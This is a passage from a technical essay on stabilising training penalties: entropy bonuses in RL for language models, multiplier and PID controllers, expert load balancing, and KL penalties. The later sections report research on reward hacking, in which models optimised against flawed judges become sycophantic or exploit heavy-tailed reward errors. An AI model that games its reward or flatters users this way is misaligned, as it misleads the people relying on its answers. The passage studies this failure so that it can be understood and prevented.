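summed over the whole vocabulary and measured in nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is 0.69 nats for two tokens and about 11.9 for a vocabulary of 152,064. Researchers average H over many positions in many answers to get the entropy of the policy.

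An entropy bonus is a penalty on low entropy, which changes the objective to

task loss − β × H

This formula contains no target entropy. The bonus always pushes entropy up, and developers choose β hoping that the reward will stop the rise at the right level.

### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the tokens in an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

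How training on a token changes entropy depends on how probable the token already was. Entropy falls when training promotes a likely token or suppresses an unlikely one, and rises when training promotes an unlikely token or suppresses a likely one (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*). In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive that, to a first approximation, entropy falls overall when tokens with high advantages also tend to have high probabilities. A model that is already fairly good at a task meets this condition, so training on that task usually lowers its entropy.

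The fall in entropy then reinforces itself. As probability concentrates on a few outputs, the model samples fewer alternatives. Training can reward only the answers the model produces, so the same outputs are rewarded again and become more probable. Researchers call the result entropy collapse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports an example in a four-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions using a search tool. Without an entropy bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

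Collapse also slows learning. When all the answers in a group are alike, their rewards are alike too, and every advantage is close to zero. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that, for a simplified policy, the slope of the average reward is at most twice the entropy, so such a policy stops learning when its entropy reaches zero.

### Opposite failures from a constant coefficient

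The clearest evidence comes from *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model. Mistral trained a three-billion-parameter model on two sets of problems, using the same bonus coefficient for both. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the problems were all mathematics, but exploded when they also included code.

The coefficient has a narrow useful range. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a coefficient of 0.005, and its entropy exploded at step 40. The model's probabilities became nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and its answers turned into largely meaningless strings. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause an explosion.

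A constant coefficient can also work for a while and then fail. Shen used a constant coefficient of 0.002 on a smaller mathematics model. Entropy held steady at first but fluctuated sharply after about step 200, while test scores stopped improving.

The best level of entropy varies too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, found that a larger bonus improved accuracy on hard competition problems but reduced it on easy school problems. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and answers became much longer. They also found that a model's entropy before training depends on the model, the problems and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens), so a coefficient tuned for one run may not suit another that starts at a different entropy.

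Verma tried two constant bonuses on the search model and concluded that such a bonus has "no stable setting". The larger one made entropy explode. Verma reports in the main text that the smaller one let entropy collapse again, but lists its result in an appendix table as a slower explosion. These were small runs by one practitioner, and testing two coefficients cannot show that every value between them would fail.

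### Does the balance exist?

A problem with only two possible answers allows an exact test of Verma's claim. Let the better answer earn Δ more reward than the other, let p be its probability, and let x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which the model can adjust. Gradient descent on −Δp − βH then moves x at the rate

p(1 − p)(Δ − βx)

If β is zero, x rises for ever and the entropy falls towards zero. With any positive β, x rises while it is below Δ/β and falls while it is above, so the only equilibrium is at

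p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/β))

This equilibrium is stable, and the model reaches it from any starting point. Its entropy, however, depends on the reward gap:

| Reward gap Δ | Coefficient β | Probability of better answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.365 |

Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 cuts entropy by three quarters. To keep entropy at 0.365, the developers would have to double β as well.

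In the two-answer problem, a disturbance to p shrinks as long as Δ and β stay the same, so the entropy moves only because the equilibrium has moved. Einstein's model fails differently, because a tiny displacement grows even when the conditions have not changed. More curvature would stabilize an unstable equilibrium, but correcting for one that shifts requires a coefficient that adjusts to the conditions or a penalty that depends less on them.

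Verma's own explanation is that the pressure towards collapse varies during training while the bonus does not, so a coefficient that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. The comparison in *Magistral* fits this account if the two sets of problems have different typical reward gaps. But the simple result may not hold for a language model, which makes thousands of choices from a huge vocabulary.

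### Large vocabularies

Suppose that one token is right and N others are equally wrong. The equilibrium becomes

p = 1/(1 + N·exp(−Δ/β))

The equilibrium is still unique and stable, but a small change in conditions can raise its entropy sharply. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and a reward gap of 1, raising the bonus coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the equilibrium entropy from 0.007 to 10.8 nats. With only two tokens, the same change leaves the entropy below 0.001 nats.

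Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 drove a model to the maximum possible entropy. They attribute this to the many rare tokens. In the model they examined, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens typically had a probability above one in a million, and the logarithm in the entropy formula is largest in magnitude for the rest.

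That explanation is incomplete, as Hu and colleagues partly acknowledge. The push on a token's score is also multiplied by the token's own probability, so a rare token receives hardly any push directly. Shared parameters could explain how rare tokens rise anyway, because a single change inside a network can raise the scores of thousands of them at once. Petrenko and colleagues include such interactions between tokens in their exact formula but omit them from their simpler version. It is unknown how much these interactions contribute to real entropy explosions.

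### Long answers and true runaway

Long answers can produce true instability. Suppose that an answer consists of ten choices between two options and earns a reward of 1 only if all ten are right. Let each choice be right with probability p. One choice affects the reward only if the other nine are right, so its reward gap is p⁹, and balance requires

p⁹ = β ln(p/(1 − p))

With β = 0.1, this equation has three solutions:

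| Probability that a choice is right | Entropy per choice (nats) | Chance that all ten are right | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.1% | Stable |
| 0.805 | 0.493 | 11% | Unstable |
| 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 99.95% | Stable |

The equilibrium at 0.805 is unstable in the same sense as Einstein's universe. A model that starts just above it becomes almost certain of every choice, and one that starts just below it ends up guessing. Each error makes the other choices matter less, which weakens the effect of the reward, so the bonus causes more errors.

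In this example, no constant coefficient can hold the entropy between about 0.15 and 0.68 nats, because every equilibrium in that range is unstable. This is the concave trade-off from the previous section, and it makes a version of Verma's claim correct, since an equilibrium exists in the middle but the model will not stay there. Entropy can also explode suddenly. Raising β from 0.21 to 0.22 removes the confident equilibrium, and a confident model's entropy climbs from 0.08 to 0.69 nats.

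Real answers are less brittle, since a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes. Still, several studies describe parts of the same loop. *TRE* (2026) argues that a single error in a chain of reasoning often invalidates everything after it. Jiang and colleagues suggest, as a possible cause of the entropy explosion they saw, that uncertainty at one token spreads to later ones. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) adds that too much randomness weakens the learning signal, and that methods meant to prevent entropy collapse can cause an explosion instead. In GRPO, if every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the group gives no learning signal and only the entropy bonus still affects the update.

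Sampling at a low temperature can cause a runaway in the other direction, toward very low entropy. It makes the answers in a group more alike, so training concentrates on the few tokens that keep appearing. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs at a temperature of 0.6 in which entropy either started extremely low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps.

These findings make a true runaway plausible but do not prove one. A direct test would be to keep the data and the coefficient fixed, raise the entropy of a settled model slightly, and see whether it fell back to its earlier level. The experiments above changed the data or the coefficient, or let training continue. If entropy explodes in such a run, the model could be leaving an unstable equilibrium or moving towards a stable one at much higher entropy.

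### Where constant coefficients work

Shen notes that a constant bonus is often enough to control entropy in robotics and games, where it can also improve performance by a large margin. These tasks have far fewer options than language generation. An Atari game has about ten actions, and standard simulated robots have three to six continuous controls and run for up to about a thousand steps. *TRE* also points out that an agent in a simple game can often recover from a bad action.

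Shen's theory suggests that the possible loss of reward from an entropy bonus grows with the length of the answer and the logarithm of the number of options, and is larger when few answers are right. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

Constant bonuses do not always fail in language models. Shen's constant bonus improved average scores over six benchmarks by 0.3 percentage points for one model and 0.9 for another. Jiang and colleagues also found a small gain, from 44.2 to 44.5 per cent, with a suitable coefficient. These modest gains are consistent with a stable equilibrium that happens to lie in a useful range.

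### A penalty with a set level

Jiang and colleagues replace the bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between the entropy and its value at the start of training. This is the quadratic penalty of the previous section. In the two-answer problem, take a set level of 0.365 nats and the penalty

(k/2)(H − 0.365)²

with k = 10, and start from a model that already favours the better answer. The entropy settles at 0.320 nats when the reward gap is 1 and at 0.283 when it is 2. The equilibrium is slightly too low in both cases, but doubling the gap moves it by only 0.037 nats, compared with 0.275 for the constant bonus.

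In the experiments, the full method scored 46.1 per cent on average, against 44.5 per cent for the ordinary bonus. The full method also restricted the penalty to plausible tokens and to the most uncertain positions in each answer, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the squared penalty alone.

### Changing the clipping range

Many developers leave out the bonus and instead change how the training method limits its updates. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, and it limits how far each token's probability can move before the model writes a new batch, commonly to 20 per cent either way. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by that much, GRPO clips the token's update, so that batch no longer pushes the probability up.

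This limit affects rare tokens most. A rewarded token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can rise to 100. Clipping therefore blocks many of the updates that would raise entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping affects entropy even when the rewards are random. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding caused by storing probabilities in a common 16-bit format makes training reach the upper limit too early, which lowers entropy further.

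The remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises only the upper limit. Hao and colleagues found that this can slow or even reverse the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit makes the collapse worse. *Magistral* reports that a higher upper limit worked on both sets of problems, maintaining entropy on mathematics alone and letting it decrease on mathematics and code combined. Clip-Higher avoids the entropy explosions seen with the bonus because it makes it easier for rare tokens that earn rewards to become more likely, without rewarding randomness itself.

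Raising the limit does not guarantee a steady level; in Verma's runs it only delayed the collapse. Verma then added Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on a small fraction of tokens, chosen from those where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly. Entropy oscillated less and less, and drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. But steady or high entropy is not always better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a Clip-Cov run finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies.

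*Magistral* also reports adjusting the upper limit between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable, and choosing 0.3 for a smaller model that began reinforcement learning with much lower entropy.

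## Can a penalty that adjusts itself hold the target?

A self-adjusting penalty can find the right coefficient in a single training run, but it does not change the curvature at the target. If the correct fixed penalty would leave the model balanced at the target like a ball on top of a hill, adjustment alone will not keep it there. That requires another term that responds to the current error, and its success depends on measuring that error accurately and promptly.

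### The multiplier method

In the cosine example, the developers want sin x to stay at or below 0.6, but the fixed penalty c·sin x does not contain the number 0.6. The multiplier method replaces c with a multiplier λ (the traditional letter, unrelated to Einstein's constant) and changes it during training at the rate

λ̇ = α(sin x − 0.6)

where α sets the speed. While sin x exceeds the limit, λ rises and the penalty grows stronger. When sin x is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. Gradient descent meanwhile keeps lowering cos x + λ sin x. The two can come to rest with a positive λ only if sin x is exactly 0.6, so nobody has to search for the coefficient.

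Ramirez and colleagues tried this on the classifier described earlier, which had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They reused the 20 numbers from 0 to 100 that they had tested as fixed coefficients, this time as speeds for the multiplier. None had worked as a coefficient, but 15 worked as speeds, ranging from 0.00215 to 100. The other five, including zero, were too slow for a run of 10,000 steps. At a speed of 0.001, for example, the multiplier had reached 1.63 on its way to 1.83, and the average probability was still only 60 per cent. The speed of a multiplier mainly affects how soon training settles, rather than where it settles, as the coefficient of a fixed penalty does.

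The multiplier added about 5 per cent to the training time of this classifier and under 2 per cent in the experiment on removing weights. A multiplier that never stops rising can also be a warning, since it often means that no model can meet the requirement.

### Friction with the wrong sign

The classifier needed nothing more, but the cosine example does. Let u be a small displacement of x from the target, h the curvature of the penalised objective there, and g′ the slope of the penalty. Combining the update rules for x and λ gives

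ü + h·u̇ + αg′²·u = 0

This equation also describes a weight on a spring, with the curvature h acting as friction. Plain gradient descent has no inertia, but the multiplier adds some because it takes time to grow and shrink. The multiplier also adds a restoring force, αg′²u, which Einstein's universe lacked.

If the curvature is positive, the weight settles. For the task loss (x − 2)² and penalty x² of the earlier example, the equation is ü + 4u̇ + 4αu = 0. A slightly displaced x returns to the target at any speed α, although it oscillates on the way if α is above 1. In the cosine example, the curvature is −1.25:

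ü − 1.25u̇ + 0.64αu = 0

Friction with the wrong sign makes each swing larger than the last. A linear system like this one is stable only if its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the determinant is 0.64α and the trace is +1.25 whatever the value of α, so no value of α makes the system stable. If α is above about 0.61, x and λ spiral outwards from the target, and if it is lower, they move away without circling. In the spiral, a displacement of 0.001 takes about 7.4 time units to reach 0.1, twice as long as with the fixed coefficient, so the multiplier slows the escape but does not prevent it.

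The remedy is the quadratic penalty from the earlier section. Adding it changes the effective coefficient to

λ + k(sin x − 0.6)

and the trace to 1.25 − 0.64k, which is negative once k exceeds about 1.95. The determinant stays the same. The next table shows the effect of k at α = 30, the speed that Ramirez and colleagues used for this example.

| k | Trace | Motion near the target | Time for a hundredfold change |
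|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.25 | Growing oscillation | 7.4 (growth) |
| 5 | −1.95 | Shrinking oscillation | 4.7 |
| 12 | −6.43 | Almost no overshoot | 1.4 |
| 20 | −11.55 | No oscillation | 2.3 |
| 100 | −62.75 | No oscillation, slow return | 15 |

The experiments agree with this calculation. Without the extra term, Ramirez and colleagues found that x either oscillated around the target or stopped at one end of the interval, depending on the limit. With k = 12, x reached the target at every limit they tested.

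The required k rises steeply as the limit approaches 1, from 4.6 at a limit of 0.8 to 12.1 at 0.9. In a real network, developers cannot calculate it in advance because it depends on the curvature at a solution they have not yet found.

### Three kinds of feedback

The economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues described the basic multiplier method in 1958, and Platt and Barr applied it to neural networks in *Constrained Differential Optimization* in 1987. Platt and Barr pointed out that quadratic penalties, then popular, might not satisfy a constraint if other forces also acted on the network. They also knew that the multiplier method tended to oscillate.

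Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised these oscillations as a familiar problem in control engineering. Engineers often use a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative responses. Consider a car climbing a hill with its cruise control set to 100 kilometres an hour. A proportional response opens the throttle further the more speed the car has lost, so the car has to stay slightly below 100 to keep the extra throttle. An integral response adds up the lost speed over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at 100. A derivative response depends on how quickly the speed is falling, so it can act before the car loses much speed.

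The ordinary multiplier method is purely integral, since λ is a running total of past violations. The version by Stooke and colleagues is

λ = K_P × current violation + K_I × running total + K_D × recent increase

with λ again kept from going below zero. For a model with many parameters, the proportional part changes the spring equation to

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

where g is the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, ∇g its slopes, A the matrix of curvatures and β the strength of the proportional response. Platt and Barr had shown that without β the system converges if A is positive in every direction. The new term can only add friction, and it adds it in the direction that changes g, where a target on a concave trade-off needs it.

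Stooke and colleagues tested the controllers in Safety Gym, simulations where robots earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. Each controller adjusted the multiplier to keep the total cost of each episode below a limit. With integral control alone, the costs of a four-legged robot rose and fell around the limit throughout training, and the multiplier was a quarter of a cycle out of step with them. Adding a proportional response removed most of this oscillation. A much faster integral response removed it too, but the robot earned less reward because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. Adding the derivative response prevented the first overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

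The settings of such a controller depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward grows tenfold, the multiplier must also grow tenfold to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning then looked nearly the same over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Momentum is the usual way to damp gradient descent, but applying it to the multiplier reduces damping. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) prove that it amounts to a proportional response with a negative sign. They also measured the effects of overshoot by training ResNet18 to recognise images while keeping at most 30 per cent of the weights active in each constrained layer. With integral control alone, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below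 the limit, so they lost weights they could have kept. Adding a proportional response brought them to between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above the limit, and raised accuracy on new images from 84.1 to 86.2 per cent. Too strong a proportional response left the network above the limit when training ended.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* explains why the proportional response works so well. If the requirement is an equality, proportional-integral control produces exactly the same sequence of models as gradient descent on the augmented Lagrangian. If it is an upper limit, the two methods have the same stable solutions but can take different paths to them. This equivalence requires one model update for each multiplier update. If developers make several model updates per multiplier update, the multiplier stays fixed after the first, and the added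 curvature disappears until the next adjustment.

### Holding a language model's entropy

As described in the previous section, Mistral tried to keep a language model's entropy steady by adjusting the clipping limit. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of correction with a proportional-integral controller. The controller changes the balance between training on successful answers, which tends to lower entropy, and training on unsuccessful ones, which tends to raise it. The method adds no entropy bonus.

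Let e be the current entropy minus the target. At each step the method calculates

w = K_P × e + K_I × (sum of earlier e)

and multiplies the updates from successful answers by 1 + w and those from unsuccessful answers by 1 − w. If entropy is too low, w is negative, so failures count for more and entropy rises. The standard settings are K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. The method changes the weights only of tokens to which the model gave a probability above 95 per cent, because this controlled entropy more steadily than changing the weights of all tokens.

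Yang and colleagues prove two theorems about when e goes to zero. When every answer comes from the current policy, they conclude that a proportional response is enough. When the answers come from a slightly older policy, as happens if training makes several updates from one batch, a proportional response leaves a lasting error and only the integral response removes it. Both proofs reduce training to the equation

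change in e per step = D − C·w

where D is the drift in entropy that would occur if w were zero, and C measures how strongly w affects entropy.

Suppose D is −0.0002 and C is 0.01. Entropy then stops falling only when w is −0.02. A proportional response with K_P = 1 produces that w only when e is −0.02, so a model with a target of 0.1 settles at 0.08. An integral response can hold w at −0.02 using the accumulated total of past errors, even when e is zero.

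The proof of the first theorem sets D to zero at the target, which means that ordinary training would leave the entropy there unchanged. This assumption is hard to accept because entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps in the paper's own comparison run, where every answer came from the current policy. If D is not zero, the proportional response leaves the same lasting error in both cases, so I would use the integral response in both.

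The proofs also treat C and D as constants and each token's score as a separate adjustable number, although the tokens of a real model share parameters. A slowly changing D does little harm. If the drift in the example doubled over 2,000 steps, the integral response would lag by only about 0.001. A falling C is more serious. C approaches zero as the entropy does, so a controller switched on after a collapse has little influence. The published code limits w to between −1 and 1 but keeps adding to the total after w reaches a limit, a flaw engineers call windup. The total can then take a long time to come back down, and entropy overshoots in the meantime.

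The controller held entropy near its target. Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and reported its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Source of the answers | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | GRPO without entropy control | 55.2% |
| Current policy | Proportional-integral | 58.7% |
| Slightly older policy | GRPO without entropy control | 49.3% |
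| Slightly older policy | Proportional only | 52.2% |
| Slightly older policy | Proportional-integral | 54.7% |

With answers from an older policy, the full controller held entropy at the target but the proportional response did not, as the second theorem predicts. Another adaptive method kept entropy above the target and scored 56.9 per cent with answers from the current policy. The controller also worked when added partway through a run, shortly before entropy would have collapsed.

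Someone still has to choose the target. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced average accuracy from 57.4 to 56.0 per cent but increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts from 72.5 to 75.5 per cent. The controller can hold either level, and the choice depends on how people will use the model.

### Sharing work among experts

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Without correction, the router may send most tokens to a handful of experts. Those experts become bottlenecks, and the others get too little training to be useful.

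The traditional remedy is a fixed penalty, called an auxiliary loss. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets out, its usual form is

n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if they share the tokens equally and 4 if a single expert receives everything with certainty. Raising the coefficient evens out the loads but can harm the main task, because some experts are better suited to some tokens.

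When the loads are equal, this penalty pushes all the probabilities down by the same amount, and because they must add up to 1, they don't change. Like the quadratic penalty, it therefore exerts no force at the target and leaves some imbalance if the task favours uneven loads.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) replaces the penalty with feedback. Each expert has a bias that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each batch, the training program raises the bias of every underloaded expert by a small fixed step and lowers the bias of every overloaded one. The bias affects only the choice of experts. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes to the output, so balancing adds no gradient that could interfere with the task. In models of one and three billion parameters, this method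 balanced loads more evenly and performed better than the auxiliary loss.

The bias is a form of integral control, because it accumulates past corrections and can stay at whatever value balances the loads. But it responds only to the direction of the error, so an expert 1 per cent over its share receives the same correction as one 50 per cent over. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that each expert's load comes within n − 1 tokens of the average, where n is the number of experts, and then stays in that range. With 64 experts, six experts per token and a batch of 64,000 tokens, the average load is 6,000 tokens and the range is 63 tokens either way, or about 1 per cent.

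A large fixed step corrects an imbalance quickly but keeps overshooting, while a small one is precise but slow. *ID Balancing* (2026) examines this trade-off in models with very many experts. It proposes corrections that grow with the error and, through a derivative response, become stronger when the imbalance is getting worse.

Developers also combine the two approaches. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that DeepSeek kept a very small auxiliary loss alongside the biases in its V3 model to guard against imbalance within individual sequences of text. The biases can interfere with this loss because they change the token counts fᵢ it uses but not the probabilities Pᵢ. Once the biases have evened out the counts over a set of tokens, an auxiliary loss on the same tokens no longer pushes the router to change its preferences, even if those preferences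 are still uneven.

### Noise, delay and biased measurements

Token counts are exact and available after every batch, but most quantities that developers want to control are harder to measure, and a proportional response passes measurement errors into the multiplier. Sohrabi and colleagues saw this when they trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten demographic groups. Strengthening the proportional response made the multipliers noisier, until training became unstable. Averaging the measured violations over time solved the problem, and training accuracy reached 92.4 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for integral control. Neither method reduced the largest gap between a group's rate and the overall rate below about 1.7 percentage points.

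Averaging past measurements delays the penalty's response. In the cosine example with α = 30 and k = 12, the target becomes unstable if each measurement of sin x arrives more than about 0.14 time units late, or about 14 steps of size 0.01. Doubling k strengthens the response that protects the target against negative curvature, but it reduces the tolerable delay to about nine steps.

A late response also lets the model break the limit for a while, and on a real robot each violation could mean a collision. Multipliers usually start at zero and rise only after violations occur. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for reinforcement learning have required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

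Systematic errors are worse than noise because averaging does not remove them. Wu, Tang and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful, provided it ranks actions correctly. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the multiplier depends on whether the cost is above or below a fixed limit. If the true cost is slightly above the limit and the estimate slightly below it, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

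Training alone can produce such errors, because a policy that minimises estimated cost tends to choose actions whose cost is underestimated. Wu and colleagues found that this underestimation was severe when the training data came from older policies, and the trained systems exceeded their limits. Integral control cannot correct this because it removes only the error it measures. If the estimate is 10 per cent too low, the controller will hold the true cost about 11 per cent above the limit.

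To fix this, they train several cost estimators and use the average plus a multiple of the spread between them. This cautious estimate reduces reward at first. They also add a quadratic penalty, which reduces the oscillations and keeps the policy close to one solution. The estimators are then trained on more data from near that solution and their estimates differ less, so the safety margin shrinks as training goes on.

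## How firmly does a penalty for moving away hold a language model near its starting point?

A KL penalty acts as a restoring force, pulling a language model back towards an earlier version of itself whenever it has moved away. But the reward also pulls on the model, so the model settles some distance from its starting point. If the penalty coefficient is small, small errors in the reward can move the model a long way. Some implementations of the penalty exert no pull at all, or push the model further away.

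### Where the model settles

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers save a frozen copy of the model to serve as the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent and the trained model gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Training then maximises

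E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward and β the penalty coefficient. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every answer the same probability. A real reference model gives nonsense a very low probability, so a strong KL penalty returns the model to its original behaviour and not to random tokens.

The best policy has a simple formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

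where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use this argument to prove that π\* is the only optimum. Every other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π\*, so the objective has a single peak. The average reward is linear in the probabilities, so all of the objective's curvature comes from the penalty. The cosmological constant could not stabilize Einstein's universe in this way.

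With two answers, let Δ be the reward gap, p the probability of the better answer and x = ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the section on entropy. Training moves x at the rate

p(1 − p)(Δ − β(x − x_ref))

where x_ref is the value of x in the reference model. The equilibrium is at x = x_ref + Δ/β. It coincides with the reference only if both answers earn the same reward, and halving β doubles its distance. The factor p(1 − p) also makes the return slow once the model is nearly certain, since it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999.

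### A network is less free than the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the probability of each answer can vary independently. Training a network changes parameters that many answers share, and the objective can have several peaks as a function of those parameters.

The ten-choice problem from the section on entropy shows how. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if all ten choices are right. Suppose the reference model guesses and β = 0.1. If the probabilities can vary freely, the only equilibrium gives the correct answer a probability of 95.6 per cent. If the model must instead use the same probability for each choice, whatever it chose before, the KL penalty works exactly like the entropy bonus, because the reference guesses. The model then again has two stable equilibria, one in which it is almost always right and one in which it keeps guessing. Only the model's flexibility differs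 between the two cases. Real networks are far more flexible than this restricted model, but nobody has shown that they are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

### Errors in the reward

Suppose the measured reward of each answer differs from its true value by at most η. The error changes both r(y)/β and ln Z by at most η/β, so the log probability of any answer at the optimum shifts by at most 2η/β. With η = 0.1, an error can multiply a probability by at most 1.22 if β is 1, 7.4 if β is 0.1, and nearly 500 million if β is 0.01.

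Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, study a related system that applies several rewards while the model generates text. Their proof that the system is stable under noisy rewards also requires the KL weight to exceed a threshold that grows with the square of the number of candidate tokens.

The bound's weakness is that η is the largest error on any possible answer, including answers nobody has checked. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a judge (a model that scores answers) that is right about typical answers but overrates rare bad ones. Suppose bad answers make up 0.1 per cent of what the reference model writes, and their true reward is −1 but the judge gives them +1. Good answers have a true reward of 0, and the judge also gives them 0. On samples from the reference model, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Optimising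 against this judge raises the share of bad answers to 0.27 per cent if β is 1, and to 95.7 per cent if β is 0.1. The bound still holds, but with η = 2 and β = 0.1 it allows a factor of e⁴⁰.

Their experiment with a real model had a similar outcome. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. The researchers considered only the correct answer and the user's answer so that they could calculate the optimum exactly. The model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, but with a KL coefficient of 0.25 and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, the optimal policy was wrong 37.7 per cent of the time.

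Correcting the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model left the error above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of those answers were correct and the judge needed little correction on them. With the same number of labels, the error fell to 2.1 per cent when the researchers drew the samples from a distribution that gives more weight to rare answers the optimised model might produce.

A better reward can make the penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on a deliberately pessimistic one did better without the penalty.

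The reference model can be wrong as well. Developers may use a model that imitates trusted human experts as the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a small divergence from the imitator does not guarantee a small divergence from the experts. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to be uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the experts would never take. Training for reward can then make those actions common with only a small increase in KL divergence.

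### Rewards with heavy tails

For some rewards, no policy maximizes the reward minus the penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

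Their construction raises the probability of answers with rewards above t without otherwise changing the answers' relative probabilities. Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t³ under the reference model and 1/t^0.8 under the new policy.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% | 6 | 0.057 |
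| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 |

If the extreme rewards are all measurement errors, the new policy is no more useful than the reference, which it matches in at least 99.6 per cent of its answers. Yet its measured reward grows without limit. Raising β does not prevent this, because the KL term shrinks while the reward grows. Z is infinite in the formula for the optimum. Einstein's universe had an unstable equilibrium, but this system has none. If the chance of exceeding t fell as e^(−t) instead, the policy in the second row would have a divergence of about 16 nats.

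Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two openly available reward models and found that the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13 nats. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. Training may also fail to find such policies, since the model learns only from answers it produces, and even the least extreme answers in the table start with a probability of one in a billion.

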